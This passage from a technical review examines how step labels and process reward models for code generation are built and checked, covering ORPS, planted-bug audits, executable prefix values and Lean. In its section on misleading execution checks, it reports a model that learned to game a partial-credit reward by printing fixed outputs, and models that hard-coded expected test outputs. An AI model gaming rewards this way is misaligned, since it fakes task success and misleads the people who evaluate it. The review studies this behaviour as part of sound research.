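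Most of the gain over a single attempt comes from running many programs and picking a good one (best-of-N). ORPS beats best-of-N by up to 7 points for three models and gives no further gain for the other two. On the easier MBPP problems, best-of-N did better than ORPS for all five models. ORPS tended to find faster programs, which its score rewards. The paper reports much higher figures, such as 77.8% for the smaller Qwen model on LBPP, for a version that uses the benchmark's own tests during the search. Those tests probably also determine the final result, so these figures are weak evidence of how well the method works.

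In ablations with the smaller Qwen model, ORPS fell from 59.9% to 43.8% when it didn't run the code, solving 26 fewer problems. When it ran the code but skipped the written reasoning before each draft, it solved 7 fewer problems than the full method, reaching 55.6%. A single attempt scored 40.1%, so execution accounts for most of ORPS's gain.

### Draft scores against line scores

Yu and colleagues also compared ORPS with line-by-line scoring, and concluded that feedback on finished programs works better because a single line gives the scorer an incomplete thought. They varied whether each line or the finished draft was scored, and whether a trained scorer or the model itself did the scoring. ORPS, in which the model scores finished drafts itself, reached 59.9%, against 32.1% and 38.3% for the two line-level versions.

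These lines are reasoning text, not code. The experiment therefore compares drafts with something close to the plan steps of the previous section, and gives no evidence about scoring lines of code such as `hi = len(a) - 1`. ORPS also had the results of running the code, while the line-level scorers had only text, so the comparison changed both the unit scored and the information available.

The ablation without execution helps to separate the two, since it scores drafts but has no test results:

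| What gets a score | Test results used | Solved on LBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts (ORPS) | Yes | 59.9% |
| Drafts (ORPS without execution) | No | 43.8% |
| Lines of reasoning, better version | No | 38.3% |

When ORPS can't run code, its lead over the better line-level version shrinks by about three quarters, to 5.5 points, or nine problems. Some of that remaining lead may be due to the unit being scored, but the experiments weren't designed to match in other respects. The trained scorer of whole drafts also did poorly, at 37.0%, which is within 5 points of either line-level version and lower than a single unscored attempt. Finishing the program before scoring it wasn't enough to make a scorer useful.

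The group gave trained scorers a second chance with better data. One learned from 13,644 labels that GPT-4o had given to lines of reasoning, and another from 836 steps that the researchers had checked by hand, with only moderate agreement between them. Yu and colleagues then gave each method the same number of calls to a model:

| Method | 20 calls | 50 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer trained on GPT-4o's labels | 44.4% | 37.0% | 35.8% |
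| Scorer trained on checked labels | 40.7% | 38.3% | 42.0% |
| REx, which repairs programs using test results | 43.2% | 53.7% | 54.3% |
| ORPS | 48.4% | 55.6% | 64.2% |

With 20 calls, ORPS was only 4 points ahead of the scorer trained on GPT-4o's labels. As the search grew, that scorer's results got worse, probably because more candidates give a scorer more chances to overrate a bad one. REx and ORPS, which both run the code, improved. This fits the view that test results matter more than the size of the step. However, at its standard settings, ORPS needs 640 calls per problem by the paper's formula.

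A draft can also pass its tests when the reasoning behind it is wrong. In the paper's main example, the task is to split a list of numbers into as few groups as possible so that the numbers in each group share a divisor greater than 1. The first draft puts a number into a group if it shares such a divisor with the group's last member. It fails three tests, and the model rates it 3. The next draft sorts the list first, mistakenly assuming that this puts numbers with a common divisor next to each other. Yu and colleagues present this draft as correct.

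But sorting doesn't do that, as the list 2, 3, 4 shows. The new draft also keeps the original mistake of comparing each number only with the last member of a group. It puts 6, 10 and 15 in a single group because 6 and 10 share the divisor 2, and 10 and 15 share 5. No number greater than 1 divides all three, so the correct answer is two groups. A judge reading the reasoning line by line could have rejected the claim about sorting as soon as it appeared, without waiting for the code.

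## Checking step labels by running code

A one-line program can show that the claim about sorting is false, so nobody has to rely on a judge's opinion. In most fields, people can check a step label only by getting another opinion about the step. With code, researchers can also run the finished program, plant a bug at a known line, have a model complete a prefix many times, or stop the program partway and compare a claim about a variable with its actual value. These checks are the argument for treating code as the best testbed for step labels, even though its steps are hard to define.

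Some of these checks also work in mathematics when there is an answer key. Researchers can plant an arithmetic error in a solution, and Math-Shepherd already samples completions. But an answer key usually holds one number per problem, and the model in the face-mask problem reached that number through nonsensical reasoning. A program has to return the right result for every test input, and a script can inspect its variables at any point while it runs.

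### How far people agree

Yu and colleagues had three authors spend 12 hours each checking steps of reasoning about programming problems, to get clean training data for a scorer. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.44. The formula is

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the share of steps on which two raters agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each of them uses each label. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. If both raters call half the steps good, $p_e$ is 0.5, and a kappa of 0.44 means that they agree on 72% of steps. If both call 80% of the steps good, they agree on 82%. With three raters, the figure is probably an average over pairs.

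So careful readers who knew the project gave opposite labels to roughly a fifth or a quarter of the steps. A scorer that disagrees with one of these readers that often could be worse than that reader, or just as good.

*Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better figure for *sampled* labels on the reasoning behind test cases. People who inspected 450 labels corrected 46, or about 10%. But they were correcting existing labels, and may well have left doubtful ones alone.

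Researchers who work on code still rely on human judgment for steps that can't be run. Fan and colleagues built a test set of sound and flawed reasoning by first sorting solutions by whether the programs passed, which they call a coarse signal. Human annotators then judged the reasoning and settled their disagreements by discussion.

### Claims about what a program does

Some reasoning steps are claims about what a program does when it runs, and running the program can check them. *StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict a program's intermediate values as well as its result. GPT-4o inserts print statements into a program after important assignments, after loops and just before the function returns. Python runs the program and records what it prints. The model then reads the code, reasons about each print statement in turn and predicts the value it prints.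 A script compares each prediction with the recorded value.

The group also tested whether a language model could replace the script. When models judged intermediate states, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B was right 64.8% of the time and GPT-4o 72.6%. The script is always right by construction, because it compares each state with the interpreter's record. If half the states in that test were correct, guessing would score 50%, and GPT-4o's kappa against the interpreter would be about 0.45. Both models are old by 2026 standards and newer ones would probably do better, but the test is useful because it measures a judge's accuracy without relying on a second judge.

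The recorded values also expose bad reasoning behind right answers. On CRUXEval, a benchmark of short Python functions, the model has to predict the output for a given input:

| Model | Intermediate values right | Final answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, before further training | 51.2% | 75.2% |
| CodeReasoner-7B, trained with final answers as the reward | 63.5% | 85.6% |
| StepCodeReasoner | 80.7% | 91.6% |

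In one of the paper's examples, a program applies Python's `capitalize()` to `XsdlqJCj`, which should give `Xsdlqjcj`. The model predicts `XsdlqjcJ`, gets two later values wrong as well, and then gives the correct final string anyway. This is the face-mask problem again, except that nobody had to read the reasoning to catch it. (Models that never trained on the print format may lose some marks for format alone, so the gaps in the first two rows could be a little too wide.)

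*ExecVerify* (2026) uses a similar reward, with equal weight on the final output and on questions about the execution steps. In a second stage, it trains the model to write programs, with the share of tests passed as the reward.

That change of reward is significant because knowing what a program does is different from knowing what to write. Take the mixed binary search that returns 1 for [1, 3] and x = 5. With print statements added, it prints that `hi` is 1 after the third line, and that `lo` and `hi` are both 1 after the loop. A model can predict all of this correctly and get full marks even though the program is wrong. StepCodeReasoner also improved only slightly at writing code. Compared with the model it started from, the share of problems it solved rose from 88.4% to 90.1% on HumanEval, from 83.5% to 85.0% on MBPP and from 18.2% to 19.4% on LiveCodeBench.

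A model could narrow this gap by writing down what each line is for in a form that Python can run. Suppose it adds one line after setting `hi`:

```python
    hi = len(a) - 1
    assert all(value >= x for value in a[hi:])
```

An `assert` line stops the program if its condition is false. This one states the invariant that a Dafny verifier would try to prove. It fails on [1, 3] with x = 5, so a script could label the line `hi = len(a) - 1` by running the assert. But the check only tests whether the line agrees with the model's stated intention. A model that plans the other loop should write `a[hi + 1:]` in the assert, and then the same line passes.

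A judge can also support a verdict with evidence that a script can check. In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), a model reads a program and either calls it correct or gives an input on which it fails. A script runs the program and a reference solution on that input and compares the results. For the mixed search, anyone can check that the program fails on [1, 3] and 5, while blaming the third line is a matter of opinion. No single run can prove a program correct, so a model that says "correct" earns a reward of 0.3 whether or not the program has a bug.

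### Planting a bug

None of this tests sampled labels, which are the main source of training data for code PRMs. One way to test them is to change one line of a working program so that it fails a test, then check whether the labels mark that line as wrong.

An audit could use the bugs already made for *Honesty Is a Race*. Researchers changed the reference solutions of MBPP problems in one place at a time, by swapping a comparison or arithmetic operator, shifting a number by one or dropping a condition. They kept a changed program only if it failed at least one hidden test that the original passed, which left 7,358 bugs in 726 problems. They made the bugs to train a model to find counterexamples, and the mutation labels of Ye and colleagues come from the same kind of change. But the location of each bug is known, which an audit needs.

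The audit would cut each buggy program after every line and have a policy complete each prefix K times. It would then record the first line that gets a bad label, and count how often that is the planted line, an earlier one or a later one. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) looks for the first error by binary search, as Dai and colleagues do, and explicitly assumes no false positives or negatives. The audit would measure how often that assumption fails.

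A calculation shows what to expect. Suppose the bug is on line 6. From each of the first five lines the policy completes the program correctly 30% of the time, and once the bug is in place it works around it 5% of the time. A line gets a bad label if all K completions fail:

| Completions per line (K) | First bad label is too early | First bad label is on the planted line | First bad label is later, or never comes |
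|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 74.7% | 20.6% | 4.7% |
| 8 | 25.7% | 49.3% | 25.0% |
| 20 | 0.4% | 35.7% | 63.9% |
| 64 | 0.0% | 3.8% | 96.2% |

Sampling more completions per line makes the labels more accurate at first, then less accurate. With few completions, the policy may fail by bad luck after a good line, so the line is labeled incorrect. With many, it will almost certainly work around a bug at least once, so the buggy line is labeled correct. The best number of completions, K, depends on the policy's ability and the problem's difficulty, so no single value suits a whole dataset.

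Recording the share of completions that pass avoids the second problem, because the true share falls from 0.30 to 0.05 at the planted line regardless of the number of samples. With 20 completions per line, the measured difference between two lines is typically off by about 0.11, so a drop of 0.25 is visible but not reliably so. With 64, the difference is off by about 0.06. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) similarly concludes that, among positive 0/1 labels, those based on the fewest successful completions are the least reliable. An audit should therefore report results for the largest drop as well as for the first bad label.

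The check should also use several policies. If the first bad label falls on different lines of the same program for a weak and a strong policy, at least one of those labels reflects the policy more than the line.

The planted line isn't always wrong. Changing `hi = len(a)` to `hi = len(a) - 1` breaks the first version of the binary search, but a policy that completes the changed prefix may write the second version, which is correct. An audit that counted this as a missed bug would mark a correct label as an error. One way to avoid this is to put the original line back into every completion that passes. If the program now fails, the completion relied on the changed line, so the change was a legitimate choice. If it still passes, the policy had worked around the changed line, for example by setting `hi` again. This test wrongly accepts the occasional fix that alters the `return` line, but it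 would remove most of the false alarms.

Planted bugs differ from natural ones in ways that make the labels look better. Each is one change in one place, and few resemble an omission such as the missing `count = 0`. MBPP programs are short, and Yu and colleagues cite an estimate that about a fifth of the test problems are in public training data, so a policy may repair a bug from memory. The policy may also be unlikely to make the planted mistake itself, which matters a good deal.

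### Studies that have run part of the audit

*SCAN* (Ding, Shi and colleagues, 2025) checked sampled labels for mathematics solutions against the human labels in ProcessBench. Four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters each wrote eight completions from every step. The paper then compared the first step from which no completion reached the correct answer with the first step that people had marked wrong.

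Some labels came too early and others too late, much as in the calculation above. The early ones were concentrated on questions the completing model rarely solved. The late ones were common even on questions a model usually solved, especially for the stronger Qwen model, which was good at correcting mistakes. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the same problem. On questions that a model usually solved, its first bad label was generally near the true error but often not on it.

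Ding and colleagues correct for the policy by dividing each label by the policy's success rate on the whole question:

$$\hat c = \min\left(\frac{c}{SC},\ 1\right)$$

Here $c$ is the share of completions from the step that succeed, and $SC$ is the share of the policy's solutions that succeed when it starts from scratch. A strong policy with $c$ = 0.45 and $SC$ = 0.9 and a weak one with $c$ = 0.1 and $SC$ = 0.2 both score 0.5. FunPRM's label correction has a similar aim and uses finished programs. Neither method can distinguish a wrong step from one that the policy handles badly, and SCAN still uses human judgments as its ground truth.

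The closest study for code tests opinion against measurements instead of treating opinion as the standard. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran a coding agent built on the open model Qwen3.6-27B eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They chose failed runs on tasks that the agent solved two to six times. For each run, they restored the agent's files to their state after various steps, let the agent continue from there many times, and ran the tests on the results. This gave them the agent's chance of success at different points in the run, and took an average of 331 continuations per run.

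Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, then read the 47 failed runs and either marked the first mistake in each or answered that there was none. They answered that there was none 26 times. Of the 162 labels, 7 fell where the agent's chance of success dropped most, 67 came before that point and 88 after it. The group also measured the chance of success directly before and after 95 of the labelled steps. It didn't drop at 64 of them, and dropped by 0.2 or more at only 4. A human annotator with a software-engineering background did little better, with 2 of 23 labels at the steepest drop.

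The labels were also poor guides to where to restart the agent. Restarting it at points chosen from the measurements raised the expected success rate from 0.44 to 0.57, while restarting it at a judge's label lowered the rate slightly.

It would be too quick to conclude that the judges had misread the runs. The chance of success at any point already allows for the mistakes that the agent is likely to make. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time after a good choice and 10% of the time after a bad one:

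| How often the agent makes the bad choice | Chance of success before the choice | Drop when it makes the bad choice |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 82% | 72 points |
| 90% of the time | 18% | 8 points |

The choice is equally bad in both rows. A judge who marks it in the second row has found a real mistake, but the measurement will show almost no drop. The study is therefore strong evidence that judges' opinions about the first mistake don't predict where an agent's chance of success drops most, and much weaker evidence that those opinions are wrong. Shen and colleagues describe their measure as relative to the agent and its budget. They also sampled both ends of the steepest drop at least 32 times in only 13 of the 47 runs, so its exact position is uncertain in many runs.

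The same arithmetic applies to planted bugs. A bug that the policy would rarely write causes a large drop in the chance of success, so it is easy to find. If the policy nearly always writes a bug, the chance of success is already low before the line appears, so the drop there is small. Good results on planted bugs would therefore overstate how well sampled labels find a policy's own habitual errors.

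### When running the code misleads

All of these checks depend on the tests being right. If a test suite is too weak, as MBPP's was for Ye and colleagues, faulty completions pass and bad lines get good labels. Correct completions can also fail, giving good lines bad labels, when tests are too strict, for instance when they require the exact wording of an error message that the task never specified. OpenAI found many flawed tests when it audited two benchmarks built from real software projects, SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and SWE-bench Pro in July 2026.

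Shen and colleagues worked with SWE-bench Verified, but their selection of tasks probably protected them somewhat from tests that reject every reasonable fix. The agent would never solve a task with such a test, and they left out the 28 tasks it never solved. They could rebuild only 70 of 94 runs exactly, because the others printed values that changed from one run to the next.

Even an accurate check can make a bad reward. *Agnostics* (Boruch-Gruszecki, Zi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3 4B to write Lua, a language for which it had seen relatively little code. Normally a program scored 1 if it passed all the tests and 0 otherwise. In one experiment, a program that ran without error but gave a wrong answer received 0.2. The model learned to aim for the 0.2, often labeling its answer a "draft" and writing a program that ignored the problem and printed something fixed, such as 0.

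Suppose an honest attempt is right 5% of the time, runs with a wrong answer 35% of the time, and crashes otherwise. It earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.12 on average, while printing 0 earns 0.2.

| Reward during training | LiveCodeBench problems in Lua | Held-out Codeforces problems |
|---|---|---|
| Full credit only | 23.0% | 24.8% |
| 0.2 for running, first run | 18.6% | 13.3% |
| 0.2 for running, second run | 20.2% | 15.6% |

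The drop on LiveCodeBench isn't convincing by itself, because two other runs with ordinary rewards and the same main settings scored 19.9% and 21.6%. The drop on Codeforces is much larger, although there are only 105 of those problems. Boruch-Gruszecki and colleagues also tried rewarding programs that passed only the public tests, and models learned to write the expected outputs into their programs.

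A script can always check whether a program runs without error, but running without error is almost no evidence that the program is on the way to being correct, and training makes it even weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues' partial credit for data-science scripts was less vulnerable to this problem because it was tiny compared with the reward for a valid submission, and a separate model wrote the messages that earned it.

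### Proof assistants and human-labelled mathematics

Lean, a proof assistant, is an alternative to code as a testbed. It checks proofs written in a formal language. Each step turns the statement to be proved into one or more new statements, and Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow from its rules. A writer can put a placeholder where part of the proof is missing, and Lean still checks the rest. Every step in an unfinished proof therefore gets an exact verdict that later steps can't change, without tests or sampled completions. In ordinary code, only type errors and other rule violations that a compiler or solver can find early get comparable verdicts.

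Lean checks only whether a step is legal, which is one of the two meanings of a good step. Suppose the task is to prove that some whole number multiplied by itself gives 9. A step that proposes 4 is legal, but it leaves the goal of proving that 4 × 4 = 9, which is impossible. To find out whether a step can lead to a proof, researchers would have to sample completions, as they would with code. The final check would be more reliable than with code, because a completed proof that Lean accepts certainly proves the stated result, while a program that passes its tests may still be wrong.

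Running code can check a wider range of material than Lean can. Models often write ordinary programs, and researchers need only a set of tests to start on a task. For Lean, someone has to state the problem formally, and a mistake in the statement leads to a valid proof of the wrong thing. Ordinary explanations, including most plan steps, have to be translated before Lean can check them, and the translation may fix or add errors unnoticed in the reasoning that the label was meant to judge.

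PRM800K and ProcessBench test whether a model reasons well in words, as people read it, more directly than running code does. Their annotators could mark a step as wrong even when the final answer was right. The PRM800K labellers (Lightman et al.) also considered whether a step was reasonable, which an interpreter doesn't report. Each label applies to a specific step and stays the same whichever model is being trained.

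Researchers can settle a disputed human label only by asking more people, and new labels take expert time. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues dropped the solutions on which too few annotators agreed. That makes the remaining labels more trustworthy, but it also removes many of the steps on which a labelling method would be hardest to judge. With code, researchers can keep such a step and collect more evidence about it by adding tests, drawing more completions or trying another policy.
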